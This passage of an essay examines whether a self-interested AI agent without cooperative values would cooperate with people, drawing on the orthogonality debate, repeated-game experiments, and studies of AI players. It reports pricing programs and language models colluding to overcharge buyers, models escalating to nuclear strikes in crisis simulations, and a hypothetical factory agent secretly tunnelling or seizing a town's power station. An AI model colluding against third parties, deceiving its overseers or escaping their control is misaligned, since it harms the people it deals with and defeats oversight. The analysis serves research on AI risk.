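The step from understanding other people's goals to sharing them is probably the weakest in Petersen's argument. A translator has to work out what an author was trying to achieve, but doesn't have to want it too. The agent could likewise use its designers' intentions to settle what "paperclip" means and give their welfare no weight. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to a similar argument, that a tyrant who wants to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent.

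*Derivation of Morality from Prudence* also begins with a person's relation to their future selves. A person can't know which future will occur, but present and future selves can each choose some of their interests, and so can keep a kind of contract across time. This approach is more promising for people, whose interests change, than for an agent that protects its final goal and already knows what it will want.

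If Petersen is right, the agent acquires cooperative values because it has to interpret a vague goal. Its good conduct would then support the hope that capable machines will be ethical, but not the claim that self-interest can produce cooperation without such values.

### Reflecting on goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for expecting a superintelligence to threaten humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need more of the general intelligence that humans have, and humans can question their goals. The orthogonality thesis, they say, holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

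Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent machine that plays Go. People who fear such machines expect it to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider this thought, but would judge any new goal by its present one, like the paperclip maximiser considering thumbtacks. A machine can also consider the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese without accepting it, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept it. If "better" means better for winning at Go, the machine will also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being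 equal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they want.

The example of the general also supports Häggström's position, because the general gives up the battle to serve a goal she keeps. But he concedes that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends that assumption by arguing that if it were false, there would have to be some goal that no capable machine could have, even if a determined society with vast resources spent a million years trying to build one that did. The argument is persuasive about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers can easily mistake this claim about possibility for the much stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with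 any goal.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that engineers can train AI systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles. Dung leaves open whether engineers could choose the reward as freely for a system that had to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn both from text. That would be good news, but because the values would come from the text, it wouldn't show that an agent that started without them could reason its way to them.

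### Moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that its goal is worthless, much as it might discover a theorem. Häggström says this would make it behave well only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truths and knowing them would make it act on them. The view that moral judgments motivate by their nature is called internalism.

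In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if beliefs alone can motivate, because an agent might also have desires strong enough to override them. Dung argues that even strong internalism offers no protection. Someone can write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. Internalists deny only that such a person sincerely makes the moral judgments they write down. A superintelligence could likewise explain correctly why killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that it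 hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

A machine that discovered and obeyed the moral truth might still be dangerous. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality requires maximising pleasure. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to rearrange all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting this happen to almost the whole accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for people.

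### Whether motive matters

Suppose the factory treats the town well only because doing so serves its goal. Immanuel Kant thought that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers acts as duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth. The customers may not mind, since they pay the same price either way. Most laws also regulate conduct rather than motives, and societies function with many people whose motives nobody has examined.

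Another argument for settling for reliable conduct is that incentives are often easier to check than values. The townspeople can find out whether the factory still needs their electricity, but they can't observe what it values. The case of the pleasure-maximising machine also shows that good intentions offer less security than they seem to. An agent that sincerely wants to do right may be harder to deter from a terrible mistake than one that wants only paperclips and stands to lose them.

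The main counterargument is that strategic good conduct, like that of Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, lasts only as long as it serves the agent's goals. If there is a 1% chance each year that the factory will stop needing the town, there is about a 39% chance that this will happen within fifty years. The factory can also end its dependence by building its own power station. A factory that cared about the farmers would leave their land alone even after it stopped needing the town.

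Reliable conduct may be enough when people control the circumstances it depends on and can see them changing, but not when the agent can change those circumstances or hide the change. A capable agent is more likely to be able to do both.

Some philosophers would object even if the factory never misbehaved. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's good treatment depends on the master's will. A town is in a similar position if it survives only because it is useful to the factory, or only because the factory is benevolent. On Pettit's view, the townspeople may be freer beside a selfish factory whose power they can cut than beside a benevolent one that nobody can stop.

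## What people do in the laboratory

If people respond to long-run self-interest, a higher chance that two players will meet again should make them cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. It should also make them fight more in a game where the loser of a fight drops out. Students playing for small sums have mostly behaved this way in both kinds of game.

### Rolling a die for the future

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) paid 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play prisoner's dilemmas through computer terminals. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. Students knew the chance of another round, which was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. They played up to ten games at each probability and never met the same partner twice. The order of pairings also ensured that nothing they did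 could affect how later partners behaved, so they had no reputation to protect.

After the first three games at each setting, students cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 1/2 and 38% when it was 3/4.

Dal Bó also used two slightly different sets of payoffs. In both, a student who cheated a cooperator got 100 points and the victim got 10. In the first version, mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points and mutual defection gave 35, so grim trigger could sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round was at least 35/65, or 0.54. In the second, those payoffs were 75 and 45, which lowered the threshold to 25/55, or 0.45. When the chance of another round was 1/2, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. When there was no chance of another round,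 mutual cooperation was no more common in the second version than in the first, which suggests that the smaller temptation to cheat in the second version doesn't explain the difference by itself.

Students still missed most of the possible gains. Even when the chance of another round was 3/4, which is above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only about 24% of rounds and both defected in nearly half. When the chance was 1/2, students cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played games with a chance of 3/4, but only 15% if they had just played single rounds. They may have used recent experience to guess which equilibrium other people would choose.

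### Practice and doubt

Earlier experiments had given less consistent results. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978 that people cooperated more when another round was more likely, but in a follow-up in 1983 they cooperated most at an intermediate chance. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, attribute the weak effects in such experiments largely to inexperience, because each subject played only one repeated game at each setting. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

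| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Players respond only weakly to the prospect of future interaction when they are new to the game, but strongly once they have experience. Experienced players are probably the better guide to how a capable reasoner would behave, since it should need less practice to work out its incentives.

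Experience doesn't always lead people to the cooperative equilibrium. By the seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it could. The 49% is an average across games with very different rates, and in some of them most people defected.

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes common only when it has the higher expected payoff even for a player who seriously doubts that the other will cooperate. Suppose the factory thinks that the town will either play grim trigger or always defect, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the town always defects, the factory loses 1 by playing grim trigger instead of always defecting, because it gets 0 rather than 1 in the first round. If the town plays grim trigger, the factory gains by doing the same, and the gain depends on the discount factor. At 0.55, the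 gain is only 0.44, so the factory should cooperate only if it is at least 69% sure that the town will play grim trigger. At 0.75, the gain is 4, and the factory needs to be only 20% sure.

Both discount factors are above the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation is an equilibrium in both situations, but people are much more likely to cooperate in situations like the second. They also adjust their expectations from game to game. Players whose last partner opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though they usually had a new partner.

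Cooperation is much rarer when partners keep changing. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people cooperated 55% of the time when pairs stayed together with a 0.9 chance of another round, but only 6% of the time when they were randomly paired again each round. In Kandori's model, the fear of spreading defection can keep anonymous strangers cooperating, but it evidently had little effect on these players.

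### When everyone knows the last round

In the other half of his sessions, Dal Bó told students exactly how many rounds they would play. He chose one, two or four rounds, because those are the average lengths of games in which the chance of another round is 0, 1/2 or 3/4. This let him separate the effect of an open future from the effect of simply playing more rounds. These are the rates of cooperation in the two longer kinds of game:

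| Round | Exactly four rounds | 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 35% | 46% |
| **2** | 22% | 41% |
| **3** | 19% | 39% |
| **4** | 11% | 35% |

In the last round of four-round games, students cooperated about as rarely as they did in one-round games. Backward induction implies that self-interested players who know each other to be rational will defect from the start, but about a third of the students didn't. Cooperation fell slowly with practice, from 32% to 21% over ten games in the four-round version and from 20% to 7% in the two-round version.

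Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation typically collapses near the end of games with a known last round. They add that the evidence is mixed on whether an uncertain end raises average cooperation, since one experiment found that people gave no more to a common fund when the end was uncertain.

The pattern resembles the one Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues derived, in which self-interested players imitate tit for tat and cheat only near the end. It could also come from habit. Dal Bó points out that in everyday life people rarely know which encounter with someone will be the last, so some may need time to adapt.

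### When the loser drops out

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model of armed rivals at the same university, with 72 students and the same three probabilities of another round. Each player made one choice per game, either to "split" the prize in every round or to "flip", which started a fight that the computer decided at random. The payoffs were the same as in the power station example, with points instead of output.

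| Chance of another round | Both cooperate (Dal Bó) | Players who chose to flip (McBride and Skaperdas) | Both split (McBride and Skaperdas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 27% | 51% |
| **0.5** | 14% | 63% | 13% |
| **0.75** | 24% | 66% | 8% |

A longer future made people more cooperative in one game and less peaceful in the other. Either player could start a fight alone, so even with no future, when 27% of players chose to flip, about half of the pairs failed to reach a settlement.

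The critical discount factor in this game is 1/3, which may be why students behaved so similarly at 0.5 and 0.75. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both of these chances than when there was no future. Afterwards, 52 students said that a longer future had made them more likely to flip and explained why. Of these, 35 had followed that pattern, compared with 4 of the other 20. The question may have prompted some of the explanations, but the result seems to come mainly from people who understood the incentives.

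It is weaker evidence that people will harm others for a long-run advantage. At 0.5 and 0.75, flipping gave both players a higher expected payoff than splitting. A student who cared as much about her partner's earnings as her own would also have flipped, unless she disliked risk or unequal outcomes. Students had no option to disarm, and in two of the three sessions the 30 points a loser gave up were worth 75 cents. Someone deciding whether to risk permanent elimination might be much more cautious.

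Tingley tested Fearon's model of a declining power in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). One player proposes how to divide a prize. If the other refuses, both pay a cost and a lottery gives one of them the whole prize. The lottery's odds shift later. Bargaining broke down more often when further rounds were more likely, especially once people had practised. This is better evidence of harmful conflict than McBride and Skaperdas's result, because fighting reduces the players' expected combined earnings. Players who cared equally about both payoffs would have had reason to avoid it.

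Whether people fight also depends on how much a fight would destroy. Smith and colleagues had people choose how heavily to arm before deciding whether to fight. When heavier arms made fights more destructive, people cooperated nearly a third more than when the damage didn't depend on arms. They also cooperated more when arms were cheap, because they bought more of them and a fight would have destroyed more.

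Smith and colleagues describe another experiment, by Lacomba and co-authors, in which the loser could destroy some or all of the prize before the winner took it. People cooperated more when losers had this option. Likewise, a factory might be less likely to seize a town's power station if it believed the town would wreck the station first.

### Whether cooperative values explain the results

The subjects' own cooperative values may still account for some of their cooperation. But kindness alone doesn't explain why cooperation in Dal Bó's single-round games fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and cooperation declined similarly whenever it couldn't be an equilibrium.

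But that decline is also consistent with a taste for reciprocity. Someone who wants to cooperate only with other cooperators will also stop cooperating after meeting enough defectors. In a repeated game she can find out whether her partner is a cooperator and respond, so the prospect of more rounds could increase her cooperation even if she cared little about her later earnings.

The strategies people use don't show whether they cooperate out of self-interest either. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed estimates for 17 experimental treatments, each with set payoffs and a set chance of another round. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most players in 15 treatments. Unconditional cooperation accounted for 8% or less in all but one treatment. Few people are therefore simply generous, but a self-interested player and one who values reciprocity could both choose tit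 for tat.

In Dal Bó's experiment, economics majors cooperated less than other students in single-round games and games with a known last round. When the game had no known last round and cooperation could be an equilibrium, the two groups did not differ significantly. If the other students were more cooperative by temperament, this apparently mattered little once self-interest also favoured cooperation. But the economics majors may just have been quicker to see that defection was the only equilibrium in the single-round and fixed-length games.

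Researchers have also replaced the human partner with a machine, for which people may feel less sympathy. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against learning algorithms, some of which imitated human play while others maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximisers. This fits the idea that social motives explain some of the gap between theory and behaviour when people play each other. But people may just have thought about the game differently when their opponent was designed only to maximise profit.

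### When the partner is a machine

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) and others call the machine penalty. This matters for an artificial agent without cooperative values, because its reason to cooperate depends on whether people will cooperate in return.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found that people were less likely to cooperate with an artificial agent than with another person in repeated games with a fixed number of rounds, but not in single-round games. They also measured what each player expected the other to do. People were more likely to defect against a partner they expected to cooperate if that partner was artificial, even when it was acting on behalf of a human. An agent therefore can't assume that people will cooperate with it just because they expect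 it to cooperate.

Conversation may solve much of this problem. In Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated games against either OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another person. The chance of another round was 0.8, well above the minimum discount factor of 0.35 at which grim trigger could sustain cooperation. People who couldn't talk to the model cooperated 49% of the time. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

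These results don't contradict the Spanish ones, because Anwar and Georgalos didn't have any pairs of people play without talking. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people who couldn't talk would have treated another person better than they treated the model.

The effect of a machine penalty on the factory's choice depends on how much doubt the factory can tolerate about the town's cooperation. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.75, the factory should cooperate if it thinks the town is at least 20% likely to reciprocate, so only a severe penalty would change its choice. With a discount factor of 0.55, the threshold is 69%, and even a small penalty could make defection the better option. If the factory can talk to the townspeople first, it has much more reason to expect cooperation.

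But it may also have less to fear from cheating them. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. In the tunnelling example, the factory gained 2 from a year of tunnelling and lost 18 if it was discovered. If the town carried out its threat to cut the power only half the time, the expected loss from discovery would fall to 9. Tunnelling would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery was below two in nine, instead of one in nine.

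When players could chat every round, about 40% of those facing the model played as if they would cooperate whatever their partner did, compared with 15% of those facing a person. The model rarely defected first, so few of the people facing it had to decide how to respond to a defection.

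## What simulated and artificial players do

People's values complicate the laboratory results, but some artificial players certainly have no cooperative values. Players in simulated populations follow fixed rules, and some pricing programs learn only from their own profits. The behavior of language models is harder to interpret.

### Tit for tat and its rivals

Around 1980, Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, had the highest total score. It won again in a larger second tournament, even though the entrants knew the results of the first.

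Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. Over 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it loses 199 to 204 against a program that always defects. It does well in a tournament because two tit-for-tat players get 600 each, while two constant defectors get 200 each. In a population with only these two types, tit for tat has the higher average when more than about one player in 400 uses it. In five-round matches that threshold rises to one in seven, and in two-round matches tit for tat never has the higher average.

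Since none of these programs has cooperative values, the tournaments support the rationality claim. They are weaker evidence about what a capable reasoner would choose, because people chose the programs' strategies and the rankings depended on what other people submitted.

Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A version that forgives one defection in ten ends this cycle after an average of nine retaliations. Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Two players using it recover from an accident after a single round of mutual defection. But if a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, because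 the other player never punishes it.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which ten classic rules competed with language models, and successful types replaced unsuccessful ones. Tit for tat started with two of the 24 places and usually kept them. In one tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, win-stay, lose-shift grew to six places and grim trigger to five. In another, the most successful player grew from two places to seven. It was a program that guessed which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best reply, which makes it the closest of the classic rules to a self-interested reasoner. When the chance of ending was 75%, tit for tat soon died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may explain some of the rankings.

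### When one player has more power

Axelrod's players were equals. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, studied pairs in which one player can do more for the other. Suppose that cooperating costs the factory and the town 4 a round each, and that each gives the other 10. If either cheats, the other stops cooperating. A player who receives a benefit *B* at a cost *c* gets *B* − *c* in every round by cooperating, or *B* once by cheating. If *w* is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good when

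(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *B*,

which means that *w* must be at least *c*/*B*. Between equals, that is 4/10, or 0.4.

Suppose the factory becomes more powerful, so its cooperation is worth more to the town and the town's cooperation is worth less to the factory. The total benefit stays at 20 and the costs don't change.

| Factory receives | Town receives | Chance of another round the factory needs | Chance the town needs |
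|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **7.5** | 12.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| **5** | 15 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| **4** | 16 | None is high enough | 0.25 |

The stronger side stops cooperating because it gets so little back. In the third row, the factory makes a profit of only 1 a round from cooperating but can get 5 by cheating once.

In this model a player can only cooperate or defect, but a real town could offer better terms. Suppose that, in the third row, the town gives the factory another 3 a round for as long as the factory cooperates. The factory then needs a chance of only 0.5, and the town needs 0.47. Bargaining can therefore preserve some of the cooperation that Colnaghi and colleagues expect to collapse, but it moves the terms towards the stronger side. The model also leaves out the possibility of the factory eliminating the town.

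Colnaghi and colleagues also looked at players who are sometimes the stronger party and sometimes the weaker one. In the prisoner's dilemma, simulated populations mostly ended up either cooperating with everyone or defecting against everyone. The result was different in the snowdrift game, where two people find their road blocked and each would like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than leave it blocked. When further dealings weren't very likely, the most successful rule for these simulated players, which have no values, was to cooperate with equals and stronger players and defect against weaker ones.

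### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs that follow fixed rules can't discover new strategies, so economists have also studied programs that learn from experience. Many of these set prices in simulated markets. Their only objective is their own profit, and nobody has taught them anything about fairness.

Two rival sellers are often in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each would earn still more by undercutting the other and taking its customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a market of this kind. A Q-learning program estimates the profit each price will bring, including discounted profit from later rounds. It mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects its estimates as results come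 in.

If a program learned that undercutting starts a long price war, it would have the same choice as the factory agent playing against grim trigger. It would therefore keep its price high only if its discount factor was high enough.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one undercut the others, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues got the same result when they gave the sellers different costs or demand, changed the number of sellers, or added uncertainty. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices became harder to sustain when all the programs had a lower discount factor.

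This is some of the best evidence for the behaviour claim. The programs had no cooperative values and no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to cooperate and to punish defectors. It is also evidence against the ethics claim, because the cooperation came at the expense of the buyers, who weren't players in the game and couldn't punish the sellers.

It is less clear how often learning programs behave like this. Some economists doubt that the Q-learning programs learned to collude rather than keeping prices high by mistake. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, note that later results for Q-learning depended on technical settings and on whether the sellers used the same algorithm. They tested seven other learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were near the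 competitive level in 25 of the 28 possible pairings.

One exception, a method that favours options it knows little about, kept prices near the maximum when it played a copy of itself. It learned only from its own profits and never used its rival's price. High prices alone therefore don't prove that a program has learned to punish its rival. This makes the punishment phase in Calvano and colleagues' experiment more important evidence than the prices.

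When both sellers learned only from their own results, they typically needed between a hundred thousand and ten million rounds to reach the competitive outcomes. At one price change an hour, a million rounds would take more than a century.

### Language models as sellers

Language models adapt much faster, and a company can give one a goal in plain English. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The models tended to raise or lower their prices after a competitor did the same. When the experimenters inserted worries about a price war into a model's reasoning and let it continue from there, it charged significantly more. The worries therefore seem to have influenced the prices, rather than being made up afterwards to explain them.

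Keppo and colleagues varied how far ahead the models looked. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told each copy to maximise its profit over a longer or shorter period. These are the resulting prices:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two short-sighted** | About 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two patient** | 22% |
| **Three patient** | 36% |
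| **Four patient** | 11% |
| **Five patient** | 3% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the difference between the first and third rows. The fall with four and five sellers also fits the theory, although the peak at three is odd. Prices were also lower, at 7% above the competitive level, when one seller had less information about its competitor's past prices and so couldn't reliably detect undercutting.

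Patient language models did not sustain high prices when paired with Q-learning programs. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the programs, which could not interpret the models' signals. Two players can both be willing to cooperate and still fail because neither can interpret the other. A difference in ability mattered less. When a larger language model faced a smaller one, the larger set the price, the smaller followed, and prices were 21% above the competitive level.

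Small choices by the seller's programmers can reverse these results. Bichler and colleagues tested two kinds of model with the same goal. Models that received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, even in the market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. Models that received a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price when they played each other.

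Bichler and colleagues also wrote a simple program that imitated the second kind of model. It kept most of its previous plan, gave more weight to prices that had recently been profitable and rarely tried higher ones. These rules were enough to reproduce the models' main behaviour, including their profitable undercutting of slower learners. A player can therefore look shrewd without much strategic reasoning.

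### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

The pricing experiments had an explicit goal, but researchers have also given language models the prisoner's dilemma with little guidance about how to play. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, called the two options L and R, and used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

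Four of the models always cooperated in the first round, and the fifth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 41 times out of 50. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed in how they handled defection. OpenAI's GPT-4o played grim trigger. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, so it cooperated even after mutual defection.

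Claude's rule won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held between the models' rules, but a selfish partner could exploit it. A partner who defected every round would get payoffs of 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, while Claude would get 0, 1, 0, 1. The partner would average 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, but would get the 5 before the 1. Constant defection is therefore the better choice for the partner if there is any chance that the game will end early. Claude followed the same rule whether the chance of ending after each round was 1% or 50%.

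Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 became less cooperative as the end became more likely, as self-interest would suggest. Payne and Alloui-Cros found an even sharper contrast between two smaller models:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini behaved much as a self-interested player would, and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when it had the least reason to, and died out.

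A game with a known last round is another useful test, because defecting in that round scores more whatever the other player does. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four of them cooperated throughout. They gave up a certain gain of 2 in the last round, so either something other than their score influenced them or they failed to notice the opportunity. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Self-interested players in the model by Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues similarly imitate tit for tat until near the end.

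Pal and colleagues' original prompt already told each model that its reward was its total number of points. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time, which would have lost them points against any partner who retaliates. Over ten rounds against grim trigger, for example, constant defection earns 14 points and cooperation earns at least 30. The models seem to have treated the added sentence as a cue for short-sighted selfishness rather than a reminder of their goal.

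### Models that reason before answering

Two studies from 2025 tested whether more reasoning corrects such mistakes, using public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a common fund. Suppose four players have 10 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and shares it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20. But each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so in a single round a selfish player contributes nothing.

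*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) both report that models trained to reason at length before they answer contribute less than models that answer directly. Contributing less is the self-interested choice in a single round, so the finding fits the idea that reasoning brings a model closer to the selfish solution. But GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and it cooperated for nine rounds out of ten when cooperation could benefit it, so reasoning does not always make models uncooperative. In a repeated game, a model that contributes too little may lose more from its partners' reactions than it saves.

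### Nuclear crisis games

In most of these games, players can gain by cooperating. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in a situation closer to the models of conflict, where a player can eliminate its rival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won immediately.

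In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a random accident in the simulation then escalated. Nuclear action made opponents back down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

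GPT-5.2 rarely defected first when it played prisoner's dilemmas against people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. It was also restrained in Payne's games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75% of the games with deadlines. A losing player that knows the last turn is near has nothing to gain later by holding back. GPT-5.2's long record of restraint also made the attack more effective, because its opponents had come to expect restraint.

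These games are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, but they are poor evidence of how often such a model would choose conflict over a worthwhile peace, because they hardly ever offered one. One side's gain was the other's loss, and the rules rewarded whichever side escalated more. In some scenarios, the models were told that their opportunity might not come again, so it is unsurprising that they reasoned like rising or declining powers that had to act soon. The stories also varied along with the deadlines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as Payne acknowledges.

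### Why language models don't settle the question

After a language model has learned from human writing, its developers reward it for answers that people find helpful and harmless. Payne suspects that this second stage explains GPT-5.2's usual restraint, though nobody outside OpenAI can check. If so, its cooperation is at least partly a trained habit, so it shows little about what an agent without cooperative values would do.

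A model that stops cooperating may be playing the ruthless leader that the prompt describes, or following an instruction to win, so its defection doesn't necessarily reveal underlying self-interest. The models that turned to constant defection in Pal and colleagues' experiment weren't calculating their interests well.

Gemini's response to the chance of another round is the strongest sign of instrumental reasoning in these experiments. But the prisoner's dilemma is widely discussed, and a model could have learned from textbooks that players should defect when few rounds are likely to remain. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that nobody had written about matches between these models, so the models couldn't have copied their moves. They also point out that the models' written explanations discuss the likely length of the game and the opponent's strategy. Their reply is persuasive about individual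 moves but less so about the general lesson, which a model could have remembered and applied.

The pricing programs have a goal that is known to be selfish but reason poorly, while language models reason better but may have goals that aren't selfish. Keppo and colleagues told a language model to maximise profit, which only partly solves this problem because the instruction doesn't remove any other goals the model has learned. Developers have since released more capable models, and a few results from older ones are a weak basis for predicting how the newer ones would play.

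### Training in a world that doesn't respond

How developers train AI may also affect whether it learns to cooperate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that most training teaches a system to treat the world as fixed. A language model learns from text already written, and then from tests whose questions don't change in response to its answers. But when people use the system, other people, institutions and AI systems adapt to it.

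Suppose the factory agent learns from old records that nobody guards the ore at night. That stops being true once the agent starts stealing the ore, because the town hires guards. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change the pattern. They expect the problem to get worse as systems become more capable, since a system that exploits more patterns provokes stronger reactions.

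Trivedi and colleagues imagine restaurant-booking systems that make false reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants whose own systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. The systems might have decent goals and still reach a bad equilibrium, because none has learned to help choose a better one. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test AI systems among players that adapt to them, and to design the rules and institutions around those systems.

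The diagnosis is plausible, but "unlikely to be cooperative" is stronger than the evidence supports. Language models trained largely on fixed text did reciprocate in Pal and colleagues' games, and they coordinated on high prices in Keppo and colleagues' markets. A very capable planner might also predict that the town will hire guards without having seen a town respond to it. Practice with responsive players can also teach the wrong sort of cooperation. Calvano and colleagues' programs, which learned entirely from rivals that adapted to them, learned to overcharge their customers together.

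## Cooperation and predation observed outside the laboratory

Laboratory subjects usually play for a few dollars, and nobody knows whether language models care about their scores. Soldiers, merchants and colonial governments have made similar choices with lives and livelihoods at stake, often when dealing with people they disliked or cared little about.

### Truces in the trenches

On the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers in many places avoided killing the enemies opposite them. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system using diaries, letters and memoirs from almost every British division. Truces lasted from a few minutes to several months, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*.

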